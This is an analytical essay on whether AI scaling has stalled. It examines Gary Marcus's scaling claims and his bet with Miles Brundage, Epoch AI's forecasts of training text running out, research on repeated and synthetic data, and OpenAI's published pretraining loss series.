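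OpenAI released o1 five months later. From then on, models without reasoning training improved less than half as fast as reasoning models on Epoch AI's index. That fits his view that ordinary language models were slowing, but they had not stopped improving, and reasoning models kept the field as a whole from stalling.

When the press reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next model had disappointed, Marcus announced in *CONFIRMED* that "scaling is running out". The Obsolete Newsletter, which credited Marcus with the original phrase, argued more carefully that returns to one scaling axis, pretraining, seemed to be flattening. It distinguished this from deep learning as a whole hitting a wall, and suggested that o1 might offer another route.

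Early in 2025, Marcus reviewed his article and judged it "bang on" in most respects. He conceded that it "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", referring to an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports.

Marcus shifted his target in his Fortune essay of February 2025, saying that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He expected answering-time compute to help for a while, mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data. He doubted it would work well on open-ended problems, and he told investors to expect "a major correction, possibly soon".

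The forecast about mathematics was good, if anything too cautious. Understanding AI leaves open how far such ability extends beyond mathematics and programming. Stock prices fell sharply 21 months later, in November 2026, but "possibly soon" is too vague to score. In any case, a fall in share prices is weak evidence about whether scaling along an axis still brings technical gains.

In March 2026 Altman said he would bet that researchers could still find an architecture that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer had improved on the LSTM, an older kind of network. Marcus took this as a sign that insiders were losing faith, and wrote in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that "scaling would not lead to AGI — and it hasn't". But someone can expect a better architecture while the present one is still improving, as translation researchers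 could have in 2015 with the LSTM. The Riemann proof came eight months after Altman's remark, from a model in the existing paradigm.

By mid-November 2026, Marcus's case had become largely financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving", but thought they might not improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. That argument is compatible with all the published scaling curves.

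### Marcus's defense

Marcus says that many people misremember the 2022 article or never read it. He says it argued that scaling language models alone would not produce AGI and that developers would also need symbolic tools, and that it was not about the upper limits of AI. He repeated this in an interview with Communications of the ACM, where he also said he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the 2022 article, but Kaplan and colleagues had used it about scaling in 2020.

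Most of the article supports him. He never wrote that models would stop improving, and he did write that no single approach would be enough. But he also wrote the sentence about scaling limits, under a title that most readers would take to mean a halt. His defense in the Fortune essay is fair to his main thesis. It reprints two paragraphs that he called central to the article, but omits the next one, which contains the sentence about scaling limits, the part that later models could most easily contradict.

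Marcus also argues that recent successes are hybrids of the kind he recommended. He counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among them because it uses symbolic tools such as a code interpreter. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that it depended on Lean, a symbolic system that checks each step, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean.

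He was already using this broad definition of a hybrid in 2022, when he counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which paired neural networks with a conventional search procedure. Still, Claude belongs to the existing paradigm, and giving it a proof checker adds to that paradigm without replacing it. If every network that can run a program counts as a hybrid, almost no useful system could show that pure scaling is enough.

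### Can anyone refute the claim?

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two meanings of the scaling hypothesis. The weak hypothesis is that a model's error on held-out data falls as a power law as training compute rises. It would be refuted if the error stopped falling as compute increased. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it uninteresting by itself, because people care about lower error only for the abilities that are supposed to come with it.

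The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge as a model's error falls. An emergent ability in this sense goes sharply from almost undetectable to almost perfect, at a point that is hard to predict. This makes the hypothesis impossible to refute, because if a model lacks some ability, a supporter can always reply that the model is still too small or that a different ability will appear.

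The sharpness may also come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only when all ten are right. If each token is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the model scores 11 percent. At 90 percent per token it scores 35 percent, and at 99 percent it scores 90 percent. A smooth improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score. For this reason, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to use several kinds of metric and to register which abilities they expect before they run the experiment.

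Even the weak hypothesis needs to be stated more precisely than they suggest. The loss floor is unknown, so a supporter who sees the curve flatten can fit a higher floor afterwards and still claim that the power law holds. To rule that out, the supporter has to commit to a range for the floor before the training run.

Marcus's claim that scaling will never produce AGI is in principle easier to refute than the strong hypothesis, because it covers every scale and a single success would disprove it. The strong hypothesis says only that an ability will appear at some scale, so no number of failures at smaller scales can refute it.

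In practice it has much the same fault, because neither "AGI" nor "pure scaling" has a fixed meaning. When a system succeeds at something hard, a defender can answer that this isn't general intelligence, or that scaling alone didn't achieve it. Marcus gave both answers to the Riemann proof. Both may well be right, but he had not said beforehand what result would have changed his answer. The passing of time doesn't confirm the denial either, because "and it hasn't" would be true every year until AGI arrived.

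### Bets with dates

Marcus has been much more exact when offering to bet money. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a bet against AGI by 2029 (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against this, and an investor proposed raising the stake to ten million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). Musk did not take the bet, and the forecast failed. In August 2026, Musk predicted superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus offered another million and again got no response.

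One person, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. He and Marcus published the terms on December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes Brundage needs to be about 91 percent sure of winning to break even, though both men have promised to donate their own amount whoever wins. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

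A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide. Ten separate systems, one for each task, would not count, but some tailoring is allowed, using roughly a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks per task. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics.

| Task | Human standard | Main issue in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, with its jokes and plot twists, and summarize it without inventing anything | Ordinary adult | Reliability |
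| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Reliability |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | Invented facts |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | How many games "almost any" means |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Invented cases |
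| 6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Length achieved; "bug-free" in doubt |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | Best humans | Quality of writing |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Best humans | Quality of writing |
| 9. Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Best humans | Amount of human help |
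| 10. Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Best humans | A perfect score on 20 papers |

The deadline is more than a year away, so all ten tasks are formally open. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That estimate predates the Riemann proof and now seems too low, at least for programming and proofs. *The Pieces of AGI Are Falling Into Place*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, describes how Claude wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) of about 100,000 lines in two weeks. The work cost less than $20,000, far below the bet's limit, and the compiler could handle the Linux operating system. The task requires code without bugs, however, and handling Linux does not prove that the compiler has none.

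In mathematics, Claude and Alpöge produced 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written. Marcus and Brundage have since clarified that the test should use 20 papers from different fields, with success on all 20. If its errors were independent, a system that converted each paper correctly 95 percent of the time would have a 36 percent chance of passing, and one that did so 99 percent of the time would have an 82 percent chance. A task that requires near-perfect reliability can therefore remain unsolved through years of large improvements.

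The Riemann proof is surely important enough for the ninth task, but it probably fails the condition about human help. In the announcement Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus considers Alpöge's months of guidance essential.

The two writing tasks look hardest for Brundage. Zvi wrote in *AI #196*, in late November 2026, that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. If AI fails both tasks, it has to succeed at all of the other eight, including the Nobel-caliber discoveries. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17 percent chance (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*), well below the 91 percent he needed.

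The bet gives Marcus's thesis a deadline and a criterion, which his articles lacked, but it isn't tied to a particular scaling axis. Marcus would win even if AI could do seven of the tasks, which would be a huge advance on 2024. If Brundage won, the successful systems might well rely on proof checkers or a new architecture, in which case Marcus could still maintain that pure scaling had not been enough.

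## Forecasts that training text would run out

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, published *Will we run out of ML data?* in November 2022. Unlike Marcus's article from the same year, the paper gave a quantity and a date, estimating how much text existed for training language models and when developers would use it up. Its median date for high-quality text was 2024, which a revision in 2024 moved to 2028.

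The forecast concerns a supply limit, which is different from saturation.

### Estimating the stock and the demand

The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much text is on the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Google's index holds roughly 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the total is around 440 trillion tokens. The page count alone could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion, so the paper simulates the uncertainty and gets a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

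Much of that text is useless for training. From filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of the deduplicated text without much loss of performance. They then multiplied this amount by up to five, because developers can train on the same text more than once. In a summary with the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put this "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

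They projected demand in two ways. One was to extend the trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens. The other started from compute. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, then N = D/20, and putting this into C = 6 × N × D gives

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would therefore need about 410 trillion tokens. When the two projections were given equal weight, the median estimate for the year demand would meet supply was 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032.

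The stock of text would run out sooner if developers "overtrain" models, using more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. At five times that ratio it would last until 2027, and at a hundred times only until 2025.

### Why the date moved

The 2022 version treated high-quality and low-quality text as separate stocks. These were its median dates, with 90 percent intervals:

| Stock | From past dataset growth | From projected compute |
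|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | Mid-2024 (mid-2023 to late 2025) | Early 2024 (early 2023 to early 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

The forecast put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of it came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that repeating text did little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

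The stock grew 10- to 25-fold, but the date moved by only about four years. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, ten times as much text lasts 2.6 years longer, and 25 times as much lasts 3.7 years longer. The date is therefore not very sensitive to errors in the stock estimate, and an error of a factor of three shifts it by about 15 months. For the same reason, a newly found source of text would have to be enormous to delay the date much.

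### Training on the same text again

The cheapest way to stretch a fixed stock is to make several passes over it, which researchers call epochs. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out what repetition costs. One of their largest made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They summarized their results in a formula:

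D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R* was estimated at about 15. By this formula, four passes over the unique text are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. The multiple rises to 10.5 for 16 passes and 14.9 for 40, and it cannot exceed 16.

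The formula cannot represent extra passes making a model worse, although Muennighoff and colleagues did see loss rise in some runs with very many passes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes its training text and gets worse on new text. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so repetition harms a large model sooner than a small one. They tested the correction by using each formula to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, then training both models. The model chosen with Muennighoff's formula had 950 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 19.3 after seven passes. The one chosen with the corrected formula had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 17.7 after three.

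Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text without relying on a fitted formula for the value of repetition. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in models that saw up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. They calculated that, with 500 million unique tokens, the best model would have 164 million parameters and make 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, extra compute would raise the loss however the developer divided it between model size and passes.

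These results are less favorable than the 2023 formula, but they do not change the forecast much. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones on average, five passes are equivalent to three times the unique text, and ten passes to 5.5 times. Villalobos and colleagues had already capped the benefit at five times. The models in the two newer studies had at most about 2 billion parameters, so the figures could differ for larger commercial models.

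The point where compute stops helping also depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent with strong weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters toward zero throughout training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) combined repetition and measures against overfitting with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models that pool their predictions. At 200 million tokens, its best recipe needed 5.17 times less text than its baseline. When more compute stops helping on a fixed dataset, a different training recipe may therefore still help.

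### Synthetic text and other media

Developers can also have models write training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study that trained over 1,000 models, found that the benefit depends heavily on how this text is mixed with natural text. Training only on web text that a model had rephrased was no faster than training on the original. But with one-third rephrased text and two-thirds natural text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks had notably higher loss on many kinds of text. If the speedup held for the largest models, it would offset roughly two to two and a half years of growth in demand, though most of the mixture would still have to be natural text.

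The usual worry about synthetic text is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose rare information and end up producing nonsense. In Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* (2026), the physicist Yasser Roudi describes a study in which adding a single human data point prevented collapse. The study used simple statistical models, such as the bell curve, so it doesn't show what happens in language models. According to Live Science, no deployed AI system has yet collapsed.

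Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Producing it takes compute instead of more text. Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates very roughly that generating a good synthetic dataset would take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total compute needed.

The same study estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is around 400 trillion tokens, comparable to the stock of text. Two months earlier, Villalobos and colleagues had concluded that images and video were not plentiful enough to prevent a bottleneck. The disagreement is hard to resolve because little research shows how much a model learns about language from a second of video.

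Private messages and closed social media platforms would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, even if privacy law allowed their use. AI Snake Oil correctly argues that companies can always buy more text, but it would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

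### Adding text to a heavily trained model

When new text becomes available, a developer can save compute by continuing to train an existing model. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested this in more than 450 runs with models of up to 1 billion parameters. They first trained a base model on D₁ tokens of web text. In the second stage they either trained it on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics, or enlarged it and gave it D₂ more tokens of web text. The final loss followed this formula:

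L = E + A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁)

A longer first stage gives the second a better start, because D₁^(−α₁) gets smaller. But it moves the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each additional token in the second stage helps less. In one comparison, Liew and Kato enlarged a model from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters. The enlarged model was ahead of a new 1-billion-parameter model at first, but the new model overtook it as both trained on more text.

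The formula also implies that, given enough second-stage text, a lightly trained base model should beat a heavily trained one. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in a very small model, with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but their results were too noisy to confirm it.

A particular model can become saturated, meaning that more training text barely improves it. A company that trains last year's model on another trillion tokens and sees little improvement can't conclude that the text is worthless, since a new model might learn much more from it.

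### Other limits to 2030

Text is only one of the inputs that could run short. Epoch AI's 2024 study asked whether the compute in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, and estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
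| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits training because a model has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next. Larger models take longer to process each batch, so they can process fewer batches in a run of a few months.

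Considering all the constraints together, Epoch AI thought a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, around 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. It expected power to become the tightest constraint, followed by chips. Public text alone would support about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a quarter of the 2030 estimate. If compute grows fourfold a year, training runs would reach that level one year earlier.

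Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, found that datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. It concluded that human-written public text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole would not, because of synthetic data and other media. It also raised the estimate of the power needed for the largest training run in 2030 from 6 gigawatts to about 10. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* put the capacity of all US AI data centers at about 5 gigawatts.

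Construction time may also slow compute growth. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI built its 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, but Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the largest runs can keep growing fourfold a year only by using a rising share of the world's chips. They had room to do so in 2025, when a single leading run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity.

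### The forecasts in December 2026

The 2022 forecast's dates for running out of high-quality text have passed. Both medians were in 2024, and the later of the two intervals ended in the autumn of 2025. The quantity was about right by the forecast's definition of high-quality text, because Llama 3 was trained in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the estimated total of 10 trillion. Training continued because developers found that other text was good enough, and pretraining loss was still falling in 2026.

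Villalobos and colleagues called their own assumptions unrealistic and gave only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040. Elon Musk was less careful. He said in early 2025 that AI training had exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" during the previous year, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, but he gave no figures. Llama 3's dataset was only about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock of text, which allows for repeated passes over the same data.

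It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, because its interval began this year and its median is two years away. The variant with a forecast date of 2025 assumed that developers would overtrain their leading models a hundredfold. Meta came close with its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version only about tenfold.

The forecast is hard to check because some leading developers keep their datasets secret. OpenAI and Google, for example, did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues used each model's training compute to estimate that it was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Assuming 100 tokens per parameter would raise the estimate to about 29 trillion.

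If datasets have kept growing 2.4-fold a year since early 2024, the largest should now contain roughly 100 to 150 trillion tokens. A leading developer could test this by publishing its total, but 100 trillion tokens could all be different, or could be 20 trillion used five times, or mostly synthetic text. To judge whether training text is running out, outsiders would also need to know how many unique human-written tokens the developer used and how many times it trained on them.

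### How to distinguish a shortage from saturation

Progress could continue for years after the text ran out. A developer with a fixed dataset can still make the model larger, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute with model and data scaled together, before performance levelled off. An outsider who waited for performance to level off would therefore notice the shortage late, and might mistake it for saturation.

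A developer can distinguish the two without new text by training models of the same size on a random quarter of its text, on half and on all of it, making one pass each time. The data term in the Chinchilla formula is B/D^β, with β near 0.35, so each doubling of D, the amount of text, should lower the loss by about 78 percent (2^(−0.35)) as much as the previous doubling did. If going from a quarter to a half lowers the loss by 0.050, going from a half to the whole should lower it by about 0.039. The unknown loss floor cancels out of these differences.

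A result near 0.039 would mean that text still helps as much as expected, so any slowdown would come from the shortage. A result of 0.010 would indicate saturation, and buying more text of the same kind would help little. Each run needs its own learning-rate schedule, because mismatched schedules misled Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. The expected range must also allow for random variation between runs.

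The random split matters because developers tend to use their best text first, so later additions are worse and bring smaller gains. That can look like saturation when the real problem is a shortage of good text. Comparing repeated text with fresh text of the same quality, as Chai and Xiong did, avoids this confusion. If the fresh text lowers the loss at the expected rate and the repeated text doesn't, the developer has run short of text.

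Outsiders who can't run these experiments on a company's private data can still watch its spending. In 2024 the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Companies that pay sharply rising prices for ordinary text presumably still find it useful. If they stopped buying it even when it was cheap, saturation would be the more likely explanation, unless they had found a better substitute.

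## Pretraining: the reports of 2024 and the loss figures published in 2026

Within five days in November 2024, three news organizations reported that the newest large models had disappointed the companies training them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had apparently increased their inputs and gained too little, which would mean pretraining was saturated and not just short of text. Outsiders couldn't check this because the companies treated their loss figures as trade secrets. OpenAI published its figures on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4.

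### Orion and the "plateau"

The technology news site The Information published the first report, about a model code-named Orion that OpenAI had been training as the successor to GPT-4. Orion outperformed earlier models, but "the increase in quality was far smaller" than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to a passage quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024. Some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was no more reliable than its predecessor at programming.

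Reuters then published an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year to start a rival, Safe Superintelligence. Few people had done more to promote scaling. He said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that researchers were once again looking for the next idea. Bloomberg then reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was behind schedule. Altman replied in a post on X that there was no wall, but gave no figures.

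These reports compared the models with what the companies had hoped for, or with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and neither is a reference curve. GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later wrote that each half step in the company's version numbers meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute, which would give Orion about ten times the compute of GPT-4. If quality rises with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase should bring about 54 percent as much improvement as a 70-fold increase. People who expected another jump like the last one would have been disappointed even if the scaling law had held perfectly.

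In a December talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Sutskever predicted that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to supply data, which he compared to a fossil fuel.

That claim is about the supply of text, but a limited supply could help explain the plateau in results he had described to Reuters. Under the Chinchilla formula, returns fall when a developer adds compute but can't add text.

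Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with a colleague on AI Snake Oil that month, replied that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. They argued that people inside the industry have a poor record of forecasting AI and have incentives that change with their jobs. Sutskever had a reason to praise scaling while he was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money, and a reason to say that something else mattered more once he was at a start-up with much less capital. Altman still had an incentive to praise scaling. A change of mind by a well-placed person was therefore weak evidence in either direction, though Sutskever could still have been right.

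### Small models and scarce chips

A rival explanation for the reports is that the large companies might have stopped releasing very large models because smaller ones had become a better use of their money and chips.

Understanding AI described a year in which this seemed to be happening. Google's mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as its largest earlier model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google then released the small Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beat 1.5 Pro on important benchmarks, but it released no new Ultra-class model during this period. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for later in 2024, but it deleted the promise from its website and did not release the model.

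The research firm SemiAnalysis contradicted Bloomberg's account of the missing model. It wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had scaled as expected, and that the company was using it internally to write training data and to score Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers during training. Anthropic's prices make this plausible. The company charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a company can transfer most of a large model's ability to one that costs a fifth as much to use, it has little reason to sell the large one.

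Anthropic's later figures fit this account but don't prove it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its improved October 2024 version had the same pretraining loss, so the improvement came after pretraining. A large model acting as a teacher could have produced it, but so could ordinary reinforcement learning. A loss figure for Claude 3.5 Opus would show whether that model had scaled as expected.

Chips were also a constraint. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fourfold a year, they would have reached ten times that by November 2024. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in a long run. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore occupy 25,000 H100s for almost eight months, or 100,000 for about two. Clusters of 100,000 began operating only in the second half of 2024. Most of the models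 people compared with GPT-4 that autumn had been trained on smaller clusters, and many had been designed to be cheap to run.

So in November 2024 there had been few attempts to raise pretraining compute far above GPT-4's level. Orion was one of the exceptions.

### The release of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and said the company had run out of GPUs, so most paying customers would have to wait. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, the company's standard model.

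GPT-4.5 clearly outperformed GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests. It correctly answered 62.5 percent of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o, and scored 36.7 percent on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 9.3 percent. But o3-mini, a small model with reasoning training, scored 87.3 percent on the same contest and cost $4.40 per million output tokens. Reasoning models produce many more tokens per answer, which narrows the difference in cost, but not enough to make GPT-4.5 competitive for mathematics.

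AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, is a broader measure and shows a similar pattern. GPT-4o scores 127, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. GPT-4.5's ten-point gain over GPT-4o is real, but OpenAI could gain 22 points by adding reasoning training to a cheaper model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025.

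This supports the view that money was better spent after pretraining in those years, but it provides little evidence about whether pretraining had stopped working, which has to be judged by loss.

### OpenAI's loss series

Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* included a chart of the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, meaning the models as they stood after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured all of them on what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot of the company's own code. These are some of the values, two of them rounded by Pachocki himself:

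| Model | Date | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| Models of early 2026 | About February 2026 | About 0.87 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

The loss fell by about 0.04 from March 2023 to February 2026, or roughly 0.001 a month. Over the next nine months it fell by about 0.11, or 0.012 a month, about ten times as fast.

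METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies, fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break, which they put in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Their first line is steeper than the slope calculated above because it includes the large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Other reasonable fits give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The exact ratio shouldn't carry much weight, because METR chose the breakpoint by fitting the same data and only a few models come after it.

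Thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training. This flat stretch resembles the plateau that Sutskever described, but it could mean either that OpenAI tried to improve its base models and failed or that it hardly tried. The order of the points favors the second reading. In February 2025 OpenAI had a base model at 0.876, but two months later it released o3 with a base at 0.902, and GPT-5.2, at the end of the year, was still close to GPT-4's level. The company chose to build on worse base models than the one it had, presumably because they were cheaper to run.

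Several of the 13 models on the chart probably did not come from separate pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimals, and o3 differs by only 0.002, as one would expect if OpenAI had trained all three from the same base model or versions of it. The chart may therefore represent far fewer than 13 large pretraining runs.

### Did GPT-4.5 fall short of the curve?

GPT-4.5 is the only model in the flat stretch trained with a large increase in compute, so it is the most direct test of the 2024 reports.

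By Karpathy's rule of thumb, GPT-4 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.5 about ten times that of GPT-4. Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor. If E is the loss floor, the second fall should therefore be

0.08 × (0.91 − E) / (0.99 − E)

where 0.08 is the first fall, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Nobody knows E, but it can't be above 0.732, because OpenAI's internal model has already reached that value. With E at 0.73 the formula gives a fall of 0.055. With E at zero, the lowest possible value, it gives 0.074. The actual fall was 0.034, about half to two-thirds of what the law predicts.

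That is a substantial shortfall, and it looks slightly worse because two years of better training methods should also have lowered the loss. The reports of November 2024 may well have described something real. But the calculation uses a curve fitted to only two points and relies on a rule of thumb for the compute. It also requires the losses of all three models to be in the same units, which they may not have been.

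### The tokenizer

OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It switched with GPT-4o to o200k, which has about 200,000. Thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change.

A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same file splits into fewer of them, and each is harder to predict because it covers more text. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's losses on them add up to 910, its log-perplexity (the average loss per token) is 0.91. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 970 tokens and an equally good model also has a total loss of 910, its log-perplexity is 0.938, which is higher even though the model is no worse.

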